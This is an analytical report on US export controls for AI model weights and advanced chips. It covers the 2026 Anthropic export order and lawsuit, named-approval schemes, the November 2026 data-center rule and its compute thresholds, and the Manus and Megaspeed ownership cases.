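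The objection to treating access as an export is therefore strong for ordinary users, but it does not help anyone who would receive the weights themselves. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both regard that as a much clearer case of controlled technology. BIS has since deleted ECCN 4E091, but it could restrict particular weights by letter again, or use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list that Mayer Brown mentions. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access deals with rented computing power, so it does not settle the question for models.

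### The lawsuit and the speech question

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to set aside the order. It argued, among other things, that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

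That argument alone might have failed, since section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, even one not on the control list. Legion would still have had a good case that remote access transfers no item. But it also needed to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual statute for challenging agency decisions.

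The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on 31 July by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. If another company received a similar letter, neither it nor the government would have a precedent to rely on.

Legion had also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting under the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act has no such bar, so the argument against export controls would have to rest on the First Amendment.

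The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because they wanted to publish source code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A panel of another appeals court had ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

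Model weights are harder to describe as speech. No one writes them line by line, and a person who reads the billions of numbers learns almost nothing from them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, which resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do. The speech claim is probably strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights and weakest for one selling a closed copy to a single foreign customer. Because 4E091 excluded published weights, BIS had avoided the case where the claim is strongest.

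Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the ban was justified. Under the June letter, Anthropic had no comparable protections. The order took effect at once, and the company had to persuade the department to lift it.

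### Validated end users

BIS has run a more orderly system of named approval, the validated end user program, since 2007. Suppliers can send an approved company specified items without applying for a license each time. BIS created the program for civilian companies in China and soon extended it to India. In October 2024 it added a version for data centers, so that operators in countries subject to the chip controls could get a facility approved instead of waiting for a license for each shipment.

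The company that wants the items can apply, or a supplier can apply on its behalf. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviews the application. They consider whether the company's work is civilian, whether it has complied with US export rules and whether it will accept on-site inspections. A data-center operator also has to describe its customers and its physical and network security. Later guidelines added the ownership and staffing checks that AIA's storage conditions partly reuse.

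An approval covers particular items at particular sites, so an operator that opens another data center cannot assume the approval extends to it. Approving by name and site avoids some of the trouble with corporate families. An exporter checks a name and an address and does not have to identify the ultimate parent, because the committee has already examined the owners.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-center version in two. A "universal" validated end user needed only one approval to build in most of the world, but had to be headquartered in the United States or another listed country. It also had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in listed countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. A "national" validated end user could come from any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5. It got approval for one country at a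 time, and its computing power there was capped at 5,064 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 320,000 advanced chips. BIS therefore combined named approval with a headquarters test, which determined which approval a company could seek.

The committee must be unanimous to approve a company, but can remove one by majority vote. A company can lose approval without misconduct. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the approvals of chip factories in China owned by Samsung and SK Hynix, both headquartered in South Korea. BIS did not accuse them of diverting equipment, but it considered the approvals a loophole. It gave the companies 120 days to prepare. The companies later obtained yearly licenses for 2026, which kept the factories running but left them dependent on renewal.

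### Authorized users under AUKUS

The State Department runs another list of approved organizations, for defense trade among the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Since September 2024, companies have been able to send many military items and related technical data between the three countries without a license. The exemption is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which are separate from the EAR.

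Congress made the exemption conditional on the State Department certifying that Australia and the United Kingdom had export controls comparable to those of the United States and would offer a similar exemption in return. The department certified both countries in August 2024. Both governments therefore knew what they had to do to qualify, whereas Poland could not tell from BIS's criteria what it had to do to get on the AIA list.

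A British or Australian company applies through its own government, which vets it. The State Department then makes its own check before adding the company to the list of authorized users. American companies register with the State Department instead. For classified items, each company has to meet its government's security rules. An employee who is also a citizen of a fourth country generally needs a security clearance. Transfers must stay within the three countries, and some especially sensitive technologies are excluded.

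The regulation has no headquarters test. The British arm of a French defense group can seek approval, and whoever vets it must judge whether the French parent is a problem. Under AIA, location mattered much less for weights, and a French parent would have been automatically acceptable.

An approved company can later lose access to the exemption. For each transfer, the exporter must confirm through the State Department's online system that the recipient is an authorized user at that time, so a company that drops off the list can receive nothing more under the exemption. A company also becomes ineligible if the department bars it from defense trade. The department can also suspend the entire exemption on security or foreign-policy grounds.

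### Named approval compared with a headquarters test

| | AIA's test for weights | June 2026 letters | Validated end users | AUKUS authorized users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exporter | The Commerce Secretary | A committee of four departments | The home government and the State Department |
| Basis for the decision | Headquarters, location and storage | No published criteria | Civilian use, compliance and security | Vetting by both governments |
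| How a recipient loses eligibility | A change of owner, site or country list | A change to the annex at any time | A majority vote of the committee | Removal from the list |

A headquarters test is faster than named approval for most recipients. An exporter can clear a German company with no foreign parent in an afternoon, while a validated end user has to prepare a long application and wait for four departments. Named approval can be quick if officials check little. In the June annex, the department cleared more than 100 institutions within two weeks of the first letter. That left no time to inspect buildings or trace owners, so the department probably relied on what it and Anthropic already knew about these organizations.

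Officials can also remove an organization from an approved list faster than they can revise a country list. This is valuable when the recipient only has access to a model, because the developer can cut off that access. It helps less when the recipient has the weights, because an organization removed from the list keeps its copy. Most of the vetting for weights therefore has to happen before approval.

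Before applying, a company can usually tell whether it meets a headquarters test, except in cases like Halyard's, where control and management are spread across several countries, but it cannot predict how officials will judge it by name. Once a company is on a list, though, its suppliers have a definite answer and don't need to argue about what "ultimate parent" means. How long that answer lasts depends on the scheme. Samsung had four months' notice and Anthropic had 90 minutes. HSF Kramer warns that BIS's growing use of letters to single companies makes the requirements more volatile. The federal framework for new models is no easier to plan around, since even who has access to the document is still an open question, according to Conner.

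Named approval can be much more secure, because officials can consider more than where an organization is headquartered. According to Semafor, the US government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea was on the AIA list, so the company would have passed AIA's test if it had no foreign parent and stored the weights securely, regardless of its links to China.

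But excluding an organization also has a security downside. Chatham House argues that cutting off allied governments and safety institutes weakens the shared evidence needed in a crisis. The British institute was looking for weaknesses in the same models that worried U.S. officials. A short list drawn up for one country's companies can exclude the people best able to find such weaknesses.

Approving organizations by name leaves the most room for favoritism, and the June case shows why people worry about it. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The administration issued its export order after a complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that even a sound technical case needs a structured process, so that the government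 does not just take one company's word over another's. These events do not prove that the order was a punishment. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, though it was the one that received the order.

The older schemes limit this risk by requiring more than one party to agree. A single department cannot approve a validated end user over the objections of the others, and a British company needs the approval of two governments to become an authorized user under AUKUS. By contrast, in June one cabinet secretary could add or remove any organization. A headquarters test gives officials fewer chances to favor a particular company, but they can still favor countries, as BIS did when it chose the AIA list without explaining why it included Ireland but not Switzerland.

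## Headquarters tests in the November 2026 rule

The rule that ended the control on model weights also created two headquarters tests for AI chips. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China. They also need a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

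Both tests took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change either test.

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data center in another country, but the company could rent the same chips from a local operator. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left such rentals outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

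BIS has narrowed this gap with a new section of the EAR, 744.24, which regulates the supply of chips to the data center instead of the rental. The exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power to or for an entity that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the data center will provide such access. BIS will review license applications case by case.

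The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, and it covers data centers in any foreign country. A German operator in Frankfurt needs a license for its chips if it will rent enough of them to a company headquartered in Hangzhou. American operators are not exempt, so the same applies to a US cloud company building in Frankfurt. Chips installed in a Virginia data center are not exported, so section 744.24 does not limit how many the Hangzhou company can rent there.

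The restriction is broad because meeting either the headquarters test or the ultimate parent test is enough to trigger it. A German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary with its headquarters in Shanghai counts as a restricted customer despite its German parent. If the carmaker only has a branch in Shanghai, the customer is a company headquartered in Germany, and the control does not apply.

The control covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters cannot use the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt a foreign-made product from US jurisdiction if only a small share of its value is controlled American content. A company in Taiwan therefore cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own servers.

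### Converting the threshold into chips

Computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. To get the TPP of a chip, an exporter multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that many companies used to train models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data, and the EAR do not count this gain. The threshold in H100s is

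12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

An operator can therefore give restricted customers access to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the limit is about 94 servers.

The number is smaller for newer chips. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for the B200 and for training on Rubin, which the company announced for release in 2026.

| Chip | Speed (trillions of operations per second) | Bits per operation | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
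|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure is less certain, because Nvidia has also published a speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second for running models. At that speed, the TPP would be 200,000 and the 61st chip would exceed the threshold. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72, so the choice of figure determines whether a single rack exceeds the threshold. A rack totals 10.1 million TPP using the lower figure, which is below the threshold, and 14.4 million using the higher one, which is above it.

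At the other extreme, an operator could supply many more of the weakest controlled chips. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a data-center chip falls under ECCN 3A090.a, the strictest part of the control list, at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if it packs enough performance into a small area. Reaching a total TPP of 12,000,000 would take 2,500 chips of 4,800 TPP or 7,500 of 1,600 TPP.

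This is a modest amount of computing power by the standards of the January 2025 rule. One exception in that rule would have let a single recipient obtain 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice as much. It is also too little to train a model of the size that the old entry for weights covered. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If training uses 40 percent of that, which is a typical rate, then 10^26 operations would take

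10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Training with eight-bit operations would halve the time, but it would still be far too slow for a commercial developer.

The low threshold still has a purpose, because BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. Several hundred H100s can run a large model for many users, train smaller models, or fine-tune a model that another company has published. But the control may also cover a good deal of ordinary commercial business, and it will cover more if BIS leaves the threshold unchanged while chips become faster and cheaper.

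### Linked sites and several customers

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Osaka and another 500 in Tokyo, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a license.

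If the sites are not linked, the Chinese company can use both. This gap is of limited use for training. To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, at the same 40 percent rate, a developer would need about 463 million TPP, or 39 sites at the limit. Chips training a single model have to exchange data constantly, so the network connecting those sites would probably make them linked. A finished model is easier to run at separate sites, because each site can answer its own users with its own copy.

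An operator with several Chinese customers also needs to know whether to add their computing power together. BIS refers to access for "companies" in the rule's summary and for "an entity" in the background section. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5 million TPP at one site, the operator is over the threshold if it adds the amounts together but well under it if it counts each company separately. A cautious operator would add them. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for public comment, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to restricted customers from the rest.

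### Later changes of use and the 90-day deadline

Suppose a Japanese operator installs 2,000 H100s for local banks and, a year later, leases 900 of them to a company from Hangzhou. The exporter did nothing wrong, since it had no reason to expect a Chinese customer. But 900 H100s come to 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a license before it starts the new service, even though the chips never leave the building. BIS can require the license because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer. The requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

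Some operators were already providing this much computing power to companies from D:5 countries when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must have a license, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary license application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the effective date might not have an answer until the deadline.

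BIS says that an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual, because the normal consequence of acting without a required license is a penalty. It may reflect doubt about the extent of BIS's authority. Continuing an existing service is not obviously a new transfer, and operators had advice from BIS in 2009 and 2014 that the service was outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments.

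BIS had been more lenient in May. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters about direct sales to companies from D:5 countries, but said that "until further notice" the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using their chips. BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The November rule is stricter for large Chinese customers and the operators that serve them because it sets a date. It has a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

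### Why recommender systems are exempt

The license requirement does not apply to computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts each user of a shop or social network sees. BIS exempted these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to China's large online retailers and social media companies, which need many chips to rank items for hundreds of millions of people.

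The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses them. Customers must use the chips only for the exempt purpose, and companies must file reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night does not qualify. An operator may find it hard to tell exempt use from other use, because cloud providers generally do not inspect their customers' workloads.

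### The five countries and the American exemption

Until November, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy advanced chips without a license. BIS now requires a license for exports to Malaysia and the other four countries, and for transfers within them, because it considers the risk of diversion from them unacceptable. It reviews applications case by case. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

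According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion for American companies applies if the ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, and if the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports. BIS has posted instructions for these reports on its website under "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns that they may change.

The exemption, like License Exception AIA for weights, is a permission with "or" between its two conditions, but this time BIS appears to require only one of them. In its summary of the rule, BIS describes either an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent as enough. A US cloud company can therefore run its Malaysian data center through a subsidiary headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, even though that subsidiary would have failed BIS's test for weights in 2025.

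The wording could also help foreign groups that have American subsidiaries. A Japanese company that buys chips for its own branch in Malaysia needs a license. If its California subsidiary buys them for the same site, the subsidiary appears to qualify because its own headquarters is in the United States. A Chinese group could not do the same, because the older requirement for companies with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country would still apply to its subsidiary.

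### How this differs from the allied list of 2025

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes the AI Diffusion Rule as a global licensing framework with three tiers of countries. In the top tier, BIS treated companies from the United States and eighteen allied destinations largely alike. The November rule has no such tier. In the five countries, a company headquartered in London or Tokyo needs the same license as a local company, while an American company needs no such license.

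However, British and Japanese companies have not lost an exemption they would have had in 2025. AIA covered chips only in the listed countries, so even an American company could not have used it in Malaysia. The table compares the 2025 rule as BIS wrote it with the present rule. It assumes none of the companies has a parent in another country or rents computing power to restricted customers.

| Buyer of advanced chips | 2025 rule (never enforced) | Rule since 19 November 2026 |
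|---|---|---|
| US company, for a site in Malaysia | License, with a presumption of approval | No license if the reports are filed |
| British company, for a site in Malaysia | License, with a presumption of approval | License, reviewed case by case |
| Malaysian company, for a site in Malaysia | License, subject to a national ceiling | License, reviewed case by case |
| British company, for a site in London | No license under AIA, with a signed certification | No license |

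Under the November rule, the British company is better off in London because it does not have to sign a certification, but worse off in Malaysia because it has lost the presumption of approval and its American rivals no longer need a license. Cloud customers in Malaysia may prefer a provider that can get new chips without waiting for a US license.

The risk of diversion alone does not easily justify this difference. In 2025 BIS judged that companies headquartered in Britain and Japan were safe enough to hold the weights of the most advanced American models, and it has not removed either country from its most favored country group. The better argument for the exemption is that American authorities can more easily obtain records from a company based in the United States and punish its managers. The exemption also benefits American cloud companies commercially, whether or not that was part of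 its purpose.

### The government's reasons and the timing

BIS calls the data-center control "a logical extension" of the requirement for direct sales. If a Chinese company cannot buy a large number of chips for a site in Malaysia, BIS sees little point in letting it rent them there. The agency is concerned that companies could use the computing power to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

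The argument is sound for large clusters, because a developer can train a model on rented chips as well as on its own and then download the weights. But renting is easier to reverse than selling. An operator can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to, whereas sold chips are much harder to recover. This is a reason to review rentals case by case, as BIS has chosen to do, instead of presuming denial.

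Unusually, BIS announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS is responsible for the EAR. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was scrambling to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The administration released the rule as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Reuters notes that he often makes threats about technology before such meetings, so the administration may also have wanted leverage.

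Before November, BIS had begun to address remote access through license conditions. Under its January 2026 policy on certain chips for China, published in the Federal Register, a buyer had to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Those conditions applied only to chips under that policy, while the November control also applies in countries where nobody needed a license to buy the chips.

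### Responses from governments and companies

Singapore's government responded within a day, calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries said they were discussing the scope of the controls with American officials and affected companies. They are also looking for ways to give Singapore companies and legitimate foreign businesses there trusted access to chips. That would probably require approving companies by name or persuading BIS to extend the exemption beyond American companies.

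Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its own controls. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, according to EconoTimes. The ministry was also checking whether the company Speedmatrix had lawfully reexported chips it brought into the country. The permits could support a request for better treatment, but they cover only chips that physically leave Malaysia, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Johor without moving them.

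China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Both tests affect data-center companies in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian operator now needs a license to buy new chips, whoever its customers are, and planning to rent many of them to Chinese companies is likely to make approval harder. EconoTimes reports that Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects companies that serve both sides to find the choice "progressively harder" until they have to decide. The rule still lets an operator serve Chinese customers below the threshold, run recommender systems for them, or apply for a license.

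### What still controls model weights

Neither test applies to model weights. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, closed weights ordinarily fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the control list. Most EAR99 exports need no license. Published weights remain outside the EAR. Weights that a developer made for a specific military purpose could still fall under another entry or under the State Department's arms-export rules.

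An exporter needs a license to send EAR99 items to certain embargoed countries, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and to most companies on the Entity List. It also needs one for some uses and users connected with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These controls depend on the destination, the named recipient or the use, not on where an ultimate parent is headquartered. An unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically covered, because BIS has suspended its ownership rule for affiliates.

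AIA would have admitted or excluded the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese group depending on how one read the word "or". Now, if neither the subsidiary nor its parent is on a restricted list and the developer knows of no prohibited use, an American developer can ordinarily send the subsidiary the weights of its best closed model without a license. It would need a license to send the advanced chips needed to run the model. The same is true of an ordinary civilian company in Shanghai. The control list no longer stops developers from handing over their weights to either company, though they have strong commercial reasons not to.

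BIS could still restrict particular weights at short notice by an is-informed letter or through the control list's temporary category. The unpublished federal framework for new models can also affect a release without any entry in the EAR.

The data-center control could also affect companies that use a model without holding its weights. If a Chinese company sends questions to an American model running in Tokyo, it benefits from computing power there without renting chips. BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access" is broad enough that a lawyer could argue the control applies. Most customers would fall below the threshold, since few send enough questions to keep 758 H100s busy, but a large Chinese company that built its products on the model might exceed it.

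## How the wrong recipients pass a headquarters test and the right ones fail it

A headquarters test can fail by letting through a company that the government wanted to exclude, or by blocking one that would have been a safe recipient. The wrong company gets through a permission, such as License Exception AIA, by qualifying for it, and gets through a restriction, such as the 2023 license requirement for chips, by not counting as a Chinese company.

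Two recent cases show how this can happen. Manus, an AI company, moved from China to Singapore, and Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. There is no public evidence that either company received the weights of a controlled model, but the problems with headquarters and ownership would be the same for weights. Evidence would be harder to find, because customs data recorded Megaspeed's imports and an auditor can count its chips, while copied weights don't go through customs.

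The table lists six kinds of wrong recipient, the wording that can let each one through and an amendment that would help.

| Wrong recipient | Wording that lets it through | Possible amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Company that moves its headquarters | "Headquartered" refers only to the present | Count the former headquarters for several years |
| Subsidiary with a hidden parent | "Ultimate parent company" may not include an individual, and AIA required no statement of ownership for weights | Cover anyone who controls the recipient, and require it to name its owners |
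| Joint venture | "Ultimate parent" is singular | Count every owner above a stated share, and require all of them to qualify |
| Company under the influence of an investor, lender or customer | "Parent" may not include someone without a majority | List other signs of control, such as vetoes and board seats |
| Company sold after receiving the item | The test applies to an export, reexport or transfer | Make eligibility a continuing condition |
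| Eligible company serving ineligible customers | AIA limited service to outside customers only for chips | Add limits for weights |

### Manus and the moving headquarters

Manus's three founders started the company in Beijing in 2022, and its early investors included the Chinese technology group Tencent, according to Fintech News Singapore. Manus moved to Singapore in mid-2025. Zhang (2026), writing in The Diplomat, reports that the company moved its headquarters and core team, reincorporated in Singapore and hollowed out its Chinese operations. DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* calls such moves "Singapore-washing" when companies make them to get around US restrictions and other political obstacles. Companies also move to gain access to foreign capital and markets, so Manus's move is not in itself evidence of evasion.

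Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in late December 2025 (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would wind down its services in China, according to Capacity. On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency nevertheless prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw the deal, in what Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) describes as a one-line statement. About 100 Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again.

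After the move, Manus was incorporated in Singapore and its leaders worked there, so it would have counted as headquartered in Singapore in any ordinary sense. The 2023 chip restriction would then have applied to it only if it had a Chinese parent, and Tencent's investment does not establish that it did. Manus would not have qualified for weights under AIA, because Singapore was not a listed country. If it had moved to Dublin instead, it could have qualified within months of leaving Beijing, provided it had no parent elsewhere and stored the weights securely.

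Where a company is based matters partly because its home government can put pressure on it. Beijing undid the sale of Manus, which the test would have treated as a Singaporean company with an American parent. Forcing a company to reverse a sale is different from forcing it to hand over a file, but Beijing's order shows that China still had influence over Manus after its headquarters moved.

BIS could amend the test to count a company's former headquarters for a fixed period. With a three-year period, Manus would have remained a Chinese company for export-control purposes until mid-2028. But BIS would have treated it as Chinese even while Meta owned it, so Meta could have needed a license to supply its own subsidiary. The amendment would also penalize founders who really had left China, and the United States generally gains when founders leave. BIS could release companies early if they proved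 they had cut their ties, but officials would then have to judge each case. Capacity suggests that even a real separation may not be enough if a company developed its technology in China.

### Megaspeed and the hidden parent

Megaspeed began as a Singapore subsidiary of 7Road. Thairath describes 7Road as a major Chinese gaming company, while Senator Cotton's office describes it as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, her company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who now runs Megaspeed. The 2023 chip restriction took effect that month, but the timing alone does not establish a motive for the sale.

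By late 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data cited by Thairath. US investigators wanted to know whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China and whether it was Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If Megaspeed had a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, its suppliers needed licenses for sales to its data centers in Malaysia, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

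The known ownership chain does not settle the question. It ended first in the British Virgin Islands and then in Singapore, neither of which is in Country Group D:5. The phrase "ultimate parent company" also does not make clear whether an individual at the top of a chain counts. If an owner in Beijing holds a Singapore company directly, there may be no parent company to locate. If the owner uses a holding company registered in the British Virgin Islands, an exporter could argue that the holding company is run from Beijing, but would need to know where the owner works.

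Megaspeed's offices are also a reason for doubt. Senator Cotton's office mentions near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* raises the possibility that the company is a front for the Chinese government. An empty office suggests that a company's managers work somewhere else, but doesn't show where. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials believe Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. A shareholder register would not show such a connection, if it existed.

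Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's future uncertain as Megaspeed pledges to cooperate* (2026). Stanciuc, citing The New York Times, writes that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal inquiry. None of the reports establishes that Megaspeed was legally a Chinese company or that it sent chips to China.

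BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, so suppliers now need a license to send it American goods, whoever owns it. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed owned seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The listing does not automatically cover these subsidiaries for now, because a 2026 BIS notice extended the suspension of its affiliate ownership rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

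BIS could replace "ultimate parent company" in a headquarters test with "any person who ultimately controls the recipient" and require the recipient to name that person. For weights, this would add a certification that AIA did not have. Disclosure would be easy for an ordinary company, which already knows its owners. BIS would also have to choose whether to test an individual's nationality or residence. A nationality test would exclude companies owned by Chinese citizens who have lived in London for decades, while an owner could pass a residence test by moving, much as Manus did.

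### Influence without ownership

Some of Megaspeed's largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, describes records of 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. The records list a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 more. Both were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, and the records do not show who ultimately used it.

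Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies and took a pledge over some of their assets, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The $2.12 billion deposit alone equals more than 70 percent of the total assets Megaspeed reported for 2024. A company that relies on one customer for so much money may find it hard to refuse that customer's requests. But even a customer that has paid in advance is not normally a parent company. The US government added Apex and Megaspeed to the Entity List on the same day. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

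BIS could extend the test to companies in which someone from a D:5 country holds a veto, a right to appoint directors or a large secured loan, but such terms are common in ordinary business. A source told The Business Times that data-center companies often take large prepayments from customers. If BIS treated every big customer as a parent, it could stop Southeast Asian operators from raising money in a normal way. A narrower list of terms would do less harm, but companies could write their contracts to avoid it.

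A pledge could matter more for weights than for chips. If a lender seizes chips and moves them into its own company, the transfer needs a license. But a lender that seizes the shares of a company holding weights gains control of the file without anyone having to send it.

Suppose an Irish company and a Chinese company each own half of a joint venture headquartered in Dublin. If only a majority owner counts as a parent, the venture has no parent and qualifies to receive weights based on its own headquarters. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that exporters have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. It adds that BIS arguably prolonged the debate in May 2026 by writing "ultimate parent companies" in the plural.

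BIS could settle this by requiring every owner with at least half the shares to be in an eligible country. The Dublin venture would then fail. So would a similar venture between an Irish company and a Swiss one, even if the Irish partner alone ran the data center.

### Changes of owner and customers

The test in AIA applied when someone exported, reexported or transferred the weights. Selling a company's shares usually does none of these, because the same company still has the same file. A British company could therefore receive weights lawfully and then be sold to a buyer from an ineligible country. The new owner would need a license to copy the weights to its own servers, but it could direct the British company's use of them without making a copy.

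Manus's changes of ownership show how quickly eligibility could shift. Read literally, AIA would have made Manus ineligible for weights in November 2025, eligible in January 2026 because its parent was American, and ineligible again after it separated from Meta. BIS's stated reading, which required both the company and its parent to be headquartered in listed countries, would have excluded Manus throughout. But that reading would not have helped with a British company that had no parent until a foreign buyer acquired it.

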